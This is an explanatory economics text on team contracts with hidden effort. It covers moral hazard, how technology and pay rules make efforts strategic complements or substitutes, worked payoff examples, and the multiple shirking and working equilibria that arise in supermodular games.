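# Team Contracts with Hidden Effort: Strategic Complements, Strategic Substitutes and Shirking Equilibria

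## What game does a contract create among agents whose effort is hidden?

In a team contract with hidden effort, one party, the principal, pays several others, the agents, according to a result they produce together. The principal might be a firm and the agents its engineers, or the principal a client and the agents a group of contractors. The principal can see whether the project succeeded but not which agents put in effort. The subject belongs to contract theory, the branch of economics that studies how agreements shape what people do, and to game theory, because whether effort is worthwhile for one agent depends on what the others do. Agents who share a result therefore face a game, which can have more than one outcome, rather than the individual decision that a lone agent would face.

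### Moral hazard, for one agent and for a team

Moral hazard arises when a person can serve his own interest through actions that harm the other party and that the other party cannot see. The standard example is insurance, where a driver with full cover has less reason to be careful. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), a popular account of the work behind that year's economics prize, attributes the problem to a conflict of interests combined with imperfect observation. A fixed salary would be enough if interests did not conflict, and even if they did, the contract could pay for effort directly if it were perfectly observed.

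When both are present, a fixed salary fails. The agent dislikes effort and is paid the same whether he works or not, so he shirks. Pay has to depend on something the principal can observe and a court can verify, which usually means results. People respond to such pay. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström* (2016) cites Lazear's study of an auto glass company that switched from fixed pay to piece rates. Output per worker rose by 44 percent. About half of that came from the average worker's response to the incentive, and the rest from more productive people choosing to work there.

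The problem has a complete solution when there is a single agent who does not mind risk and has money. He pays the principal a fixed fee and keeps everything the project earns, so he bears the whole burden of his effort and gets the whole benefit. But many agents cannot afford the fee. Contract theorists capture this with an assumption called limited liability, under which the principal may pay an agent nothing but may never take money from him. The principal therefore cannot fine agents for failure, and can motivate them only by paying them more for success.

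A team adds a further difficulty, which Holmström (1982) set out in *Moral Hazard in Teams* in the form that economists still use. Suppose the members of a partnership divide their whole output among themselves. Effort is efficient when each member works until a little more effort would cost him as much as it adds to output. But a member who receives only half of each extra dollar, and bears all the cost of earning it, stops sooner. For everyone's effort to be efficient, each member would have to receive the whole of each extra dollar, which is impossible when they are sharing one output. Holmström's remedy is an outsider who breaks the budget, so that payments to the team no longer have to equal its output. The outsider can, for example, withhold output when it falls short. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, pointed out that this remedy does not generally produce efficient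 effort when agents dislike risk. In another version, every agent receives the full output in return for a fixed fee. Georgiadis, in *Multi-Agent Models of Moral Hazard*, observes that the outsider then earns more when the team produces less, and so has a reason to sabotage it. However, later work by Legros with Matsushima and with Matthews, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences mentions, often gets close to efficient effort with a balanced budget.

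### Work, shirk and the chance of success

The literature on team incentives mostly assumes that an outside principal owns the project. The bonuses need not add up to the project's value, and the open question is how the agents behave under them. The usual model leaves out everything else. *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations* (Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport, 2020) gives a version that can be stated in a few lines.

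Each of N agents privately and simultaneously chooses either to work, at a cost c > 0, or to shirk, at no cost. The project then succeeds with probability P, which depends on who works and rises with each additional agent who does. If the agents are identical, only the number working matters, and P(k) is the probability of success when k of them work. The principal observes only whether the project succeeds. In the simplest case, everyone knows every contract, and agents care about their expected payment minus the cost of their effort.

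A contract could pay each agent b after success and d after failure. Working raises the probability of receiving b and lowers the probability of receiving d by the same amount, so the agent's gain from working depends on the difference b − d. A positive d costs the principal money and weakens the incentive to work. A negative d would strengthen the incentive, but limited liability rules it out. The principal therefore sets d to zero, and the contract reduces to one number per agent, the bonus b for success. The agent's payoff is b times P, minus c if he works.

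From here the central rule takes one line of algebra. Suppose that k of the other agents work. An agent who joins them expects b × P(k+1) − c, and an agent who shirks expects b × P(k). He is willing to work when the first is at least as large as the second:

b × [P(k+1) − P(k)] ≥ c.

The term in square brackets is his marginal contribution, which is how much his working raises the probability of success, given who else works. He works only if the bonus times his marginal contribution is at least the cost of effort, c, so the bonus must be at least c divided by his marginal contribution.

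The condition depends on P only through this difference. An agent whose effort raises the chance of success from 0.90 to 0.95 needs a bonus of 20 times his effort cost. One who raises it from 0.10 to 0.60 needs only twice his cost, although his project is far more likely to fail. A shirker on a strong team still collects the bonus most of the time, so the principal must make working worth more to him than that income. When the two sides of the condition are equal, the agent is indifferent between working and shirking, and a bonus slightly above the threshold makes him prefer to work.

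### What counts as an outcome of the game

Because k appears in the work condition, an agent's best choice can depend on what it expects the others to do. An action is dominant if it is the agent's best choice whatever the others do. Working is dominant when the bonus exceeds the threshold even at the agent's smallest marginal contribution, and shirking is dominant when the bonus falls below the threshold even at the largest. For bonuses between these two levels, the best choice depends on the agent's expectations.

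The standard tool for that range is the Nash equilibrium, a list of choices, one for each agent, such that no agent would do better by changing only his own choice. One can think of it as a set of expectations that come true when everybody acts on them. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone, and a game may have more than one. In a working equilibrium all agents work, in a shirking equilibrium all shirk, and in a partial-effort equilibrium only some work.

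An agent may also randomize by playing a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action, such as 1/3 to working and 2/3 to shirking. In equilibrium, an agent randomizes only if working and shirking give him the same expected payoff, because otherwise he would choose the better one.

What remains is to describe how marginal contributions change as more people work. A success function is supermodular if an agent's marginal contribution rises as more others work, and submodular if it falls. For identical agents this just means that the steps P(1) − P(0), P(2) − P(1) and so on grow or shrink. When agents differ, P has to be a function of the set of people who work, and Halac and colleagues state strict supermodularity as follows: for any two sets of agents J and K, neither of which contains the other,

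P(J ∪ K) − P(J) > P(K) − P(J ∩ K).

The formula expresses the same idea. If J contains only agent 1 and K contains only agent 2, the left side is what agent 2 adds when agent 1 is already working, and the right side is what agent 2 adds when nobody else is working. Reversing the inequality gives strict submodularity.

Efforts are strategic complements if others' effort raises an agent's gain from working, and strategic substitutes if it lowers that gain. Halac (2024), in *Contracting for Coordination*, a lecture on this literature, calls the two cases increasing and decreasing externalities. A game is supermodular if efforts are strategic complements for every agent. Whether efforts are complements or substitutes matters to the principal because one agent's contract also affects other agents' incentives. In *Incentive Design with Spillovers* (2024), a small change in one member's contract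 that makes him work harder gives colleagues more reason to work if their efforts complement his, and a reason to free-ride if their efforts substitute for his.

### Two teams at a bonus of 3

Two numerical examples illustrate this. Each has a team of two agents, where each agent has an effort cost of 1 and the principal offers each agent a bonus of 3.

In the complements team, the project succeeds with probability 1/4 if neither agent works, 1/2 if one does, and 1 if both do. These probabilities come from an example that Halac uses, both alone and with colleagues. Each agent has his own task, and the project succeeds only if both tasks are completed. An agent who works always completes his task, while one who shirks completes it with probability 1/2, so two shirkers succeed with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The first agent to work adds 1/4 to the probability of success and the second adds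 1/2, so the success function is supermodular.

Each cell of the table gives agent 1's expected payoff and then agent 2's. If both work, each receives 3 for certain, and subtracting 1 for effort leaves 2. If only one works, he expects 3 × 1/2 − 1 = 0.5, and the one who shirks expects 1.5. If both shirk, each expects 3 × 1/4 = 0.75.

| Complements team | Agent 2 works | Agent 2 shirks |
|---|---|---|
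| Agent 1 works | 2, 2 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| Agent 1 shirks | 1.5, 0.5 | 0.75, 0.75 |

Take an agent who expects his colleague to work. He gets 2 by working and 1.5 by shirking, so he works. If he expects his colleague to shirk, he gets 0.5 by working and 0.75 by shirking, so he shirks too. Both working is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both shirking. The work condition gives the reason in terms of thresholds: an agent needs a bonus of 2 if the other works and 4 if the other shirks, and 3 lies in between. (There is a mixed equilibrium too, in which each agent works with probability 1/3. His colleague's average marginal contribution is then 1/3, and three times 1/3 exactly covers the cost of 1.)

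The substitutes team differs only in the probability of success when one agent works, which is 3/4 instead of 1/2. The probability is still 1/4 when nobody works and 1 when both do. Two engineers searching for the same fault in a machine might fit this pattern, because the first to search probably finds it and the second only catches what the first would have missed. The first worker adds 1/2 to the probability of success and the second adds 1/4, so the success function is submodular.

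| Substitutes team | Agent 2 works | Agent 2 shirks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 works | 2, 2 | 1.25, 2.25 |
| Agent 1 shirks | 2.25, 1.25 | 0.75, 0.75 |

An agent who expects his colleague to work now prefers to shirk, since 2.25 beats 2. An agent who expects his colleague to shirk prefers to work, since 1.25 beats 0.75. Neither both working nor both shirking survives as an equilibrium. Exactly one agent works, and because it can be either of them, there are two such equilibria. The thresholds have changed places: an agent here needs 4 if the other works and 2 if the other shirks. (In the mixed equilibrium, each works with probability 2/3.)

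Suppose the project's success is worth more to the principal than the 6 in bonuses the principal must pay for it. If both agents work, the principal keeps the whole surplus. Under the same contract, the principal expects a quarter of that surplus if both agents shirk in the complements team, and three quarters if only one agent works in the substitutes team.

The agents in the complements team prefer the working equilibrium, which pays each of them 2 instead of 0.75, but an agent who works alone gets only 0.5. Will that risk keep them from working? If a principal does not want to rely on their optimism, how much more must it pay to remove the shirking equilibrium, and could a better-designed contract do so for less? In the substitutes team, the agents will not all shirk if they reach one of the two equilibria with a single worker. But the agents are identical, the one who shirks ends up better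 off by 1, and the contract does not say who should work. Since a single number separates the two teams, we must first ask which features of the work or the contract make efforts complements or substitutes.

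## When does a contract make efforts complements, and when substitutes?

The complements team and the substitutes team differ in what a lone worker can achieve, which depends on the work itself. When each agent has his own result, the principal's pay rule can also make efforts complements or substitutes, depending on how each agent's pay varies with the other's result. This can happen even if their tasks are unrelated.

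### One shared result: the technology sets the sign

Suppose first that the principal sees only whether the project succeeded. An agent who expects k others to work gains b × [P(k+1) − P(k)] − c by working. If he expects one more colleague to work, that gain changes by

b × [P(k+2) − 2P(k+1) + P(k)].

The effort cost cancels. The bracket is the second difference of P, the amount by which one marginal contribution exceeds the previous one. It equals 1 − 2 × 1/2 + 1/4 = 1/4 in the complements team and 1 − 2 × 3/4 + 1/4 = −1/4 in the substitutes team. At a bonus of 3, a colleague's effort therefore raises an agent's gain from working by 0.75 in the complements team and lowers it by 0.75 in the substitutes team.

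If the principal sees only whether the team succeeds or fails, bonuses can strengthen or weaken the interaction between the agents' efforts, but they can't change whether those efforts are complements or substitutes. Let P(S) be the probability of success when only the agents in S work. One agent's effort changes the other's expected gain from working by the other's bonus times P({1,2}) − P({1}) − P({2}) + P(∅). Efforts are complements if this expression is positive and substitutes if it is negative. The expression is the same for both agents even if they differ in ability, so its sign determines the interaction for any positive bonuses, equal or not.

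Efforts are typically complements when every task must succeed. Economists call this O-ring production (Kremer 1993), after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The complements team, in which a shirker completes his task half the time, is an example with two agents. With n such agents, P(k) = (1/2)^(n−k), so each extra worker doubles the chance of success. In a team of ten, the first agent to work raises that chance by 1/1024 and the last raises it by 1/2.

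Rauh's *The O-ring theory of the firm* adds hidden effort to a harsher version of Kremer's idea, in which a single shirker is certain to ruin the output. The shirker's colleagues cannot make up for his lack of effort, but a worker who does exert effort can still lose his bonus through a colleague's bad luck. Splitting the work among more people makes each of them less likely to make a mistake but adds people who might make one. Rauh assumes that the second effect eventually dominates, so the chance of a flawless product falls towards zero as the team grows. The bonus needed to motivate each agent then rises with team size if the principal sees only the team's output, but falls if the principal sees each agent's output, because each agent's own task becomes less likely to go wrong. Moral hazard alone can therefore keep the firm small only when the principal sees just the team's output.

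Backup tasks work the other way. When one success among several attempts is enough, as in the two engineers' search for a fault, an agent's effort matters only if everybody else fails. If each engineer finds the fault with probability 1/2 when he works and never when he shirks, the chance of finding it is 0, 1/2 or 3/4, depending on how many work. These are the steps of the substitutes team, 1/2 and then 1/4, starting from 0 instead of 1/4, and since the work condition depends only on the steps, the incentives are identical. (A job that needs any two people out of three has steps that rise and then fall, so its technology is neither supermodular nor submodular.)

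Larger teams can contain both complements and substitutes. *Incentive Design with Spillovers* lets effort vary continuously, so the second difference becomes a cross-partial derivative, which measures how one member's effort changes the marginal effect of another's on the team's performance. Each pair of members has its own derivative, so an engineer's effort might encourage a designer to work but discourage a second engineer.

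Whether efforts are complements or substitutes also depends on how quality affects the chance of success. In that model the project succeeds with probability P(Y), where Y is the project's quality, which cannot be written into a contract. The cross-partial of P(Y) with respect to the two members' efforts is P′(Y) times the cross-partial of Y, plus P″(Y) times the product of their marginal productivities. If the chance of success levels off as quality rises, the second term is negative. Two people who improve each other's work may then still free-ride on each other, because the product is already good enough to sell.

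### Separate results: the pay rule sets the sign

Two agents now work on separate tasks, and the principal sees both results. Each agent succeeds with probability p_work if he works and p_shirk if he shirks, and neither agent's effort or luck affects the other's result. An agent's contract sets four payments: w_SS if both succeed, w_SF if only he succeeds, w_FS if only the other succeeds, and w_FF if both fail.

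Let r be the probability that the other agent succeeds. If the other does succeed, the first agent's own success is worth w_SS − w_FS to him, and if the other fails it is worth w_SF − w_FF. Working therefore raises his expected pay by

(p_work − p_shirk) × [r × (w_SS − w_FS) + (1 − r) × (w_SF − w_FF)].

When the other agent switches from shirking to working, r rises by p_work − p_shirk, and the gain from working changes by

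(p_work − p_shirk)² × (w_SS − w_SF − w_FS + w_FF).

The squared term in this cross difference is positive, so its sign depends only on the four payments. Efforts are complements if an agent's success is worth more to him when the other agent also succeeds.

The complements team with p_work = 1 and p_shirk = 1/2 illustrates this. If the principal can see each task's outcome, it can choose among the pay rules below. All three pay nothing for failure and 3 to each agent when both succeed.

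| Pay rule | Pay if both succeed | Pay if only he succeeds | Gain from working if the other works | Gain from working if the other shirks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Individual | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Relative | 3 | 5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The joint rule is the team's original contract, and its cross difference is 1/4 × 3 = 0.75, equal to the second difference of P above. For the agents, O-ring production is a joint pay rule imposed by the technology. The cross difference is zero under individual pay and 1/4 × (3 − 5) = −0.5 under relative pay. Under either of these two rules, neither agent wants to shirk, and the principal still pays 6 when both work, because an agent who works never fails in this example. If the principal could see each task, it could therefore remove the shirking equilibrium without paying more.

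The three names follow the typology in *Optimal Incentives for Teams* (Che and Yoo, 2001). An agent earns more when the other does well under joint performance pay, less under relative performance pay, and the same under individual performance pay. If an agent who fails earns nothing, two of the four payments are zero, leaving only the difference w_SS − w_SF. *Robust Performance Evaluation of Independent and Identical Agents* (Kambhampati, 2024) uses this to show that joint pay then always creates a supermodular game and relative pay a submodular one, however many levels of effort the agents can choose from.

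If an agent can earn something when he fails, knowing whether pay is joint or relative is not enough to tell whether efforts are complements or substitutes. Suppose an agent gets 2 for his own success and 1 for the other's. This is joint pay, but the cross difference is proportional to 3 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 0, so neither agent's effort affects the other's incentive. Paying both agents 3 if at least one succeeds is also joint pay, but the sum is 3 − 3 − 3 + 0 = −3, so the contract makes efforts substitutes even though the tasks are unrelated. A tournament with a prize W, where a coin toss settles ties, is relative pay. Its sum is W/2 − W − 0 + W/2 = 0, so again neither agent's effort affects the other's incentive.

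The choice among these rules need not change the principal's expected wage bill. If agents do not mind risk and failure earns nothing, an agent whose colleague works cares only about his average reward for success, p_work × w_SS + (1 − p_work) × w_SF. The expected wage bill when both work depends on the same average. Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux (2024), in their survey of this literature, *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?*, find a range of equally cheap contracts when results are independent. The principal can turn complements into substitutes by shifting money between w_SS and w_SF while keeping the average fixed. If a model assumes that the agents will play the working equilibrium, the principal has no reason to prefer one of these contracts to another.

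When the agents' luck is correlated, the direction of the correlation determines which contract is cheapest. If their results tend to rise and fall together, an agent's success is better evidence of effort when the other agent fails, so the cheapest contract pays an agent only for succeeding alone (relative pay). If their luck tends to run in opposite directions, the cheapest contract pays only when both succeed (joint pay). Fleckinger and colleagues describe the game under joint pay as a stag hunt, in which working is worthwhile only if the other agent works too, and the game under relative pay as a prisoner's dilemma, in which working is dominant although both agents would be better off if both shirked.

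The same survey recommends joint pay when efforts are "complements", but uses the word to mean that one agent's effort raises the other's chance of success, as when a retailer's advertising brings customers to a shop that sells a matching product. This spillover is a reason to reward an agent for his neighbour's results. Strategic complements require that the neighbour's effort make the agent's own effort more productive, which does not follow from the spillover.

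### Joint pay for people who work alone

Joint pay exists even where agents' tasks and luck are unrelated, although the reasoning so far suggests no particular need for it there. *Robust performance evaluation of independent agents* (Kambhampati, 2024) cites a study by Rees, Zax and Herries of 3,795 salespeople at one company. They worked alone, but performance pay for 3,287 of them put a weight of 0.7 on individual sales and 0.3 on the group's.

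Kambhampati's explanation is that a manager does not know all the ways employees might shirk. The principal in the model knows some of the agents' possible actions and judges each contract by its worst result over all the actions they might also have. Suppose that success is worth 1 to the principal and that the known way of working always succeeds, at an effort cost of 1/4. An agent who works this way for an individual bonus of 1/2 is left with 1/4. If he also has a shortcut that takes no effort, he will use it only if it succeeds more than half the time, because otherwise his expected bonus is at most 1/4. The worst case for the principal is therefore a shortcut that succeeds just over half the time, which leaves the principal with about 1/2 × (1 − 1/2) = 1/4 per agent.

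Now suppose the principal pays each agent 1/2 only when both succeed. An agent whose colleague works honestly faces the same choice as before, since the colleague never fails. But if both take the shortcut, a successful agent collects his bonus only about half the time, and the principal earns about 1/2 × (1 − 1/4) = 3/8 per agent. In this case, joint pay reduces what the principal pays agents when they both take the shortcut, but does not make them work harder.

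This complementarity becomes a drawback when agents have more shortcuts. A shortcut that costs 1/8 and succeeds slightly more than 3/4 of the time is just good enough to tempt an agent whose colleague works honestly. Once the colleague takes it too, success is worth less to each agent, and a costless shortcut that succeeds only slightly more than 5/12 of the time becomes tempting. With ever finer steps of this kind, the success rate can fall to zero. Paying only for joint success is therefore a poor guarantee. Kambhampati proves that a milder contract, which pays something for a lone success and more for a joint one, still guarantees more than the best individual contract. For two agents with the same possible actions and success-or-failure results, every best contract that treats them alike has this joint form. Relative pay cannot beat individual pay here because it rewards lone successes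 most, and these become more common when agents shirk.

The advantage of joint pay depends on which equilibrium the agents play. In Kambhampati's general result, the joint contract has a strictly better guarantee than individual pay if the principal gives any weight to the best equilibrium. If the principal always expects the worst one, the two guarantees are the same. The assumption of independent tasks also matters. Dai and Toikka (2022) consider a principal who worries that agents can affect each other's output, and find that pay proportional to the team's total output is then best. With two independent tasks, such pay has a cross difference of zero.

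### Comparison pay under a common shock

The usual argument for comparing agents is that they share some of their luck. *Explicit and Implicit Incentives for Multiple Agents* (Glover, 2012) uses a model in which there is some chance that both agents succeed whatever they do, as salespeople might in a boom. Suppose this chance is 1/2, that otherwise each agent succeeds with probability 0.8 if he works and 0.4 if he shirks, and that effort costs 1. Under individual pay, working raises an agent's chance of success only from 0.7 to 0.9, so he needs a bonus of 5, and his expected pay is 4.5. A bonus for succeeding while the other fails never pays out in a boom. If his colleague also works, this bonus has to be 25, but he collects it only 8 percent of the time, so his expected pay is 2.

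This contract makes efforts substitutes. At a bonus of 25, an agent is indifferent between working and shirking if his colleague works, and gains 2 by working if his colleague shirks. With a bonus slightly above 25, working is dominant.

But relative pay can also protect agents from bad luck. If an agent fails when everybody fails, bad luck is the likely reason, and the principal may want to spare him. This matters most when agents are risk-averse, because they demand extra pay for income swings they cannot control. For risk-averse agents with positively correlated results, Fleckinger and colleagues report that the best contract pays most for a lone success, then for a joint success, then for a joint failure, and least for a lone failure. The gap between lone and joint success (w_SF − w_SS) pushes efforts towards substitutes, while the gap between joint and lone failure (w_FF − w_FS) pushes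 them towards complements. If the second gap is larger, relative pay makes efforts complements.

In a small constructed example, an agent's low output is fully excused if the other agent's output is also low. Two agents, each with an effort cost of 1, face a common market state. Whatever they do, both have high output in the good state (probability 1/4) and low output in the bad state (probability 1/4). In the middle state (probability 1/2), an agent has high output if he works and low output if he shirks. The principal pays each agent 3 unless he alone has low output, in which case he gets nothing.

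If both work, their outputs always match, and each receives 3 − 1 = 2. If only one works, their outputs differ in the middle state, which reveals who shirked. The shirker therefore expects 3 × 1/2 = 1.5, while the worker still gets 2. If both shirk, their outputs also match, and each gets 3.

| Common-shock example | Agent 2 works | Agent 2 shirks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 works | 2, 2 | 2, 1.5 |
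| Agent 1 shirks | 1.5, 2 | 3, 3 |

An agent gains 0.5 by working if the other works and loses 1 by working if the other shirks. Efforts are therefore complements, even though each agent's output depends only on his own effort and the market. Both working and both shirking are equilibria. The agents in the complements team preferred the working equilibrium, but here they prefer the shirking one. When both shirk, the principal pays the full 6, and each agent's chance of high output is 1/4 instead of 3/4.

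An employer might offer the comparison contract because it can save money when agents are risk-averse. If agents were indifferent to risk and had no better job to go to, the employer should instead offer an individual bonus of 2 for high output, which would motivate them at an expected pay of only 1.5. But suppose that each agent could get a job worth 2 to him elsewhere. Individual pay would then have to average 3, with a gap of at least 2 between high and low output to motivate effort, for instance 3.5 and 1.5. An agent who works would still receive the lower amount whenever the market is bad, whereas the comparison contract pays him a steady 3. An agent who is indifferent to risk would accept either contract, but a risk-averse one would demand more than 3 on average before accepting the individual contract.

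In this example the principal can keep the saving and still remove the shirking equilibrium. Suppose it adds 2.5 to an agent's pay when he is the only one with high output. If only one agent works, this happens in the middle state, so his expected payoff is 3 + 2.5 × 1/2 − 1 = 3.25, more than the 3 he would get if both shirked. Working is now dominant, and when both work their outputs never differ, so the principal never pays the extra. Efforts are still complements, because an agent gains 0.5 from working if the other works and 0.25 if the other shirks. Complementarity therefore makes a second equilibrium possible but does not guarantee one.

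The remedy is free only because output is so precise. Suppose that in the middle state a working agent has high output with probability 0.9 instead of 1, independently of his colleague. When both work, each is the lone high performer 4.5 percent of the time (1/2 × 0.9 × 0.1), and the extra costs the principal about 0.11 per agent on average. The principal could recover this from agents who do not mind risk by lowering their basic pay, because the extra also rewards effort when the colleague works. For risk-averse agents, the extra adds risk to a contract meant to avoid it, and noisier output increases that risk.

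Joint failure can also be excused without any clause in the contract. Glover describes a model in which two managers have independent projects and individual bonuses, but headquarters rescues both projects if both are about to fail. Each project succeeds with probability 0.8 if its manager works and 0.6 if he shirks, and effort costs 1. Because of the rescue, a manager earns his bonus of 6.25 unless he alone fails, exactly as in the common-shock example. Each manager expects 4.25 if both work and 4.75 if both shirk, and both outcomes are equilibria. The expected bailout makes each manager's pay depend on the other's result even though their projects are independent, an argument that Glover applies to banks.

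Researchers have long known that comparison pay can have such equilibria. Mookherjee (1984), in *Optimal Incentive Schemes with Many Agents*, worked out when a principal should use independent contracts and when it should use tournaments, assuming that agents play the equilibrium the principal intends, and then discussed problems with that assumption. Glover credits Mookherjee, along with Demski and Sappington, with finding that the cheapest contract under which everybody works typically also creates other equilibria, which the agents may prefer.

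Glover's numerical example shows how expensive this can be when effort affects the two results less regularly than the formulas above assume. The contract pays an agent 10 if he succeeds and the other fails, and effort costs him 1. Working raises his chance of such a lone success from 0 to 0.1 if the other agent works, but only from 0.1 to 0.15 if the other shirks, so even a bonus for beating the other agent can make efforts complements. Both agents working is an equilibrium, in which each receives 1 on average, just enough to cover his effort. Both shirking is also an equilibrium, and each agent then keeps an average of 1. To make working dominant by raising the bonus, the principal has to double it to 20. This also doubles its expected wage bill, because lone successes still happen when both agents work. Ma (1988) showed that asking the agents for reports can often avoid this expense.

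## Why can shirking and working both be equilibria when efforts are complements?

At a bonus of 3, the complements team has a working equilibrium and a shirking equilibrium. With two agents, all four combinations of choices are easy to check. Ten agents have 1,024 combinations, but if their efforts are complements, a simple procedure finds the two most extreme equilibria in at most ten steps each.

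### Down from full effort, up from none

Suppose we add a third task and a third agent to the complements team. The project succeeds with probability 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 or 1 when none, one, two or three agents work, and effort still costs each agent 1. The marginal contributions are 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, so an agent needs a bonus of 8 if neither colleague works, 4 if one does and 2 if both do. The principal pays bonuses of 10 to agent 1, 3 to agent 2 and 1.5 to agent 3.

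If all three agents start out working and anyone who would do better by shirking stops, agent 3 stops first, because 1.5 is too little even when both colleagues work. Agent 2 then has only one working colleague, so he needs 4, gets 3, and stops too. Agent 1 needs 8 to work alone and gets 10, so he keeps working. Nobody wants to change his choice, so this is an equilibrium. If all three start out shirking, agent 1 begins to work. The other two would each need 4 to join him but get less, so they keep shirking, and the result is the same equilibrium.

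If the principal raises agent 3's bonus to 3, the two procedures reach different equilibria. When everyone starts out working, nobody stops, so all working is an equilibrium. When everyone starts out shirking, agent 1 is still the only one who switches to working, so there is also a partial-effort equilibrium in which agent 1 works alone.

The downward procedure must end because agents only ever move in one direction. Whenever somebody stops working, everyone else has less to gain from working, including those who stopped earlier, so nobody wants to start again. A team of n agents therefore needs at most n steps. Neary (2026), in *On the equilibrium lattice of supermodular games*, gives this argument and adds that the order of the steps makes no difference, since an agent who wants to stop now will still want to when fewer colleagues are working. The upward procedure is the mirror image.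 (An agent who is indifferent keeps working on the way down and keeps shirking on the way up.)

The downward procedure ends at the greatest equilibrium, in which every agent who works in any equilibrium also works. Suppose the procedure removed an agent who works in some other equilibrium, and consider the first agent from that equilibrium to stop. When he stopped, all his colleagues from that equilibrium were still working, perhaps along with others. Because efforts are complements, he had at least as much to gain from working as he has in that equilibrium, where he is willing to work, so he would not have stopped. By the same reasoning, the upward procedure ends at the least equilibrium, whose workers also work in every other equilibrium.

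Ezra, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Complexity in Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts*, apply the downward procedure to bonus contracts where each agent can choose any set of costly tasks. If the success function is supermodular, every bonus contract creates a supermodular game, so the procedure always works. The greatest equilibrium is also the best one for the principal if the bonuses total no more than the project is worth. However, under a standard assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly, no fast algorithm for choosing the bonuses can guarantee the principal any fixed fraction of the best possible profit, even with two agents.

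Topkis introduced supermodular games in 1979 and showed that they have greatest and least equilibria. Vives and Vravosinos (2024), in their survey *Strategic complementarity in games*, credit Vives with showing that the equilibria form a complete lattice, so any two equilibria have a smallest equilibrium above both and a largest one below both. Neary illustrates this with six players on a network, each of whom takes the higher of two actions only if more than 60 percent of his neighbours do. Besides the equilibria in which everybody or nobody takes the higher action, there is one in which only players 2, 3, 4 and 5 take it and another in which only players 1, 2, 3 and 6 do. Players 2 and 3 belong to both groups, but they would not keep taking the higher action if the other four did not. The downward procedure therefore removes them, and the largest equilibrium below both is the one in which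 nobody takes the higher action.

### What reasoning and experience can rule out

In an equilibrium, agents correctly predict what the others will do. A weaker assumption is that they are rational and know that their colleagues are too. An action is rationalizable if an agent could sensibly choose it given some belief about what colleagues who reason the same way will do.

With bonuses of 10, 3 and 1.5, agent 3 shirks whatever he expects the others to do. Agent 2 can work this out, so he expects at most one colleague to work, and he shirks too. This reasoning follows the steps of the downward procedure. Working is therefore not rationalizable for anyone who shirks in the greatest equilibrium, nor is shirking for anyone who works in the least equilibrium. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, proved this for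 supermodular games in general. They also showed that the same two equilibria bound what people eventually do under a wide range of rules for learning from experience.

The equilibrium is unique exactly when the greatest and least equilibria coincide, because every other equilibrium lies between them. In that case, agents can reach the equilibrium by reasoning alone, and agents who learn from experience will also reach it.

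When the bounds are far apart, the theory predicts little. In the complements team at a bonus of 3, one bound is both agents working and the other is both shirking, so no outcome is ruled out. Suppose one agent is working, the other is shirking, and each responds to the other's last choice. If the shirker moves first, he starts working, and both keep working from then on. If the worker moves first, he stops working, and both keep shirking. If they always move at the same time, they swap roles forever.

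### The range of bonuses with two equilibria

For n identical agents with the same bonus b, it is easy to find when both extremes are equilibria. All working is an equilibrium if nobody wants to stop when everybody works, so b × [P(n) − P(n−1)] must be at least c. All shirking is an equilibrium if nobody wants to be the first to work, so b × [P(1) − P(0)] must be at most c. Together these conditions give

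c / [P(n) − P(n−1)] ≤ b ≤ c / [P(1) − P(0)].

If marginal contributions rise, the last is larger than the first, so a range of bonuses always satisfies both conditions. In the complements team, this range grows quickly with the number of agents.

| Number of agents | First contribution | Last contribution | Bonuses at which both extremes are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (complements team) | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2 to 4 |
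| 3 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 2 to 8 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 1/2 | 2 to 1,024 |

The lower end of the range stays at 2 as agents are added, because the last agent to work still raises the chance of success from 1/2 to 1. The upper end doubles with each new agent, because each additional shirking colleague halves what a lone worker adds to the chance of success. Shirking is dominant below the range, and working is dominant above it.

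Here, there is no pure-strategy equilibrium in which some agents work and others shirk. In such an equilibrium, each working agent's contribution would have to be large enough to justify his effort, while what a shirking agent would add by working would have to be too small to justify his. This is impossible because the bonuses are equal and each additional worker contributes more than the one before. The partial-effort equilibrium in the earlier example existed only because agent 1 had a much larger bonus than the others.

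The minimum-bonus contract pays exactly the lower end of the range, so it always has a shirking equilibrium when contributions rise, as Georgiadis derives for two agents. Paying slightly more does not remove this equilibrium, since the bonus is still far below the upper end. The problem also appears in richer models. In *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (2026), monitoring runs in cycles under the cheapest contract that makes all working an equilibrium, and an example shows that all shirking can then be an equilibrium too.

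Raising the bonus never lowers the greatest or least equilibrium, but they may rise at different bonuses. In the complements team, the greatest equilibrium changes from shirking to working at a bonus of 2, and the least at a bonus of 4. Raising the bonus from 1 to 3 therefore makes working together worthwhile, but agents who expect each other to shirk still have no reason to work.

### The mixed equilibrium as a tipping point

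At a bonus of 3, the complements team also has a mixed equilibrium in which each agent works with probability 1/3. Each agent's expected payoff is then 1, and the project succeeds with probability 4/9. More generally, if an agent's colleague works with probability q, the agent's own work raises the expected probability of success by (1 − q) × 1/4 + q × 1/2 = (1 + q)/4. With a bonus of b, he is indifferent between working and shirking when b(1 + q)/4 = 1.

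A small error in beliefs moves the agents away from this equilibrium. Suppose an agent thinks his colleague works with probability 0.4. Working then gains him 3 × 1.4/4 − 1 = 0.05, so he works for certain. His colleague sees him working, becomes more optimistic and works too, which reinforces the original error. If the agent's estimate had been 0.3, he would have lost 0.025 by working, and both would have moved towards shirking in the same way.

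Echenique and Edlin (2004), in *Mixed equilibria are unstable in games of strategic complements*, proved that this instability arises whenever complementarity is strict, under two assumptions about learning. People choose what is best given their current expectations, without trying to influence others' later choices, and they expect more of the higher action after seeing more of it. In the mixed equilibrium of the complements team, both agents work in one project out of nine and both shirk in four out of nine, so sooner or later chance alone would produce a run of one or the other and shift their expectations.

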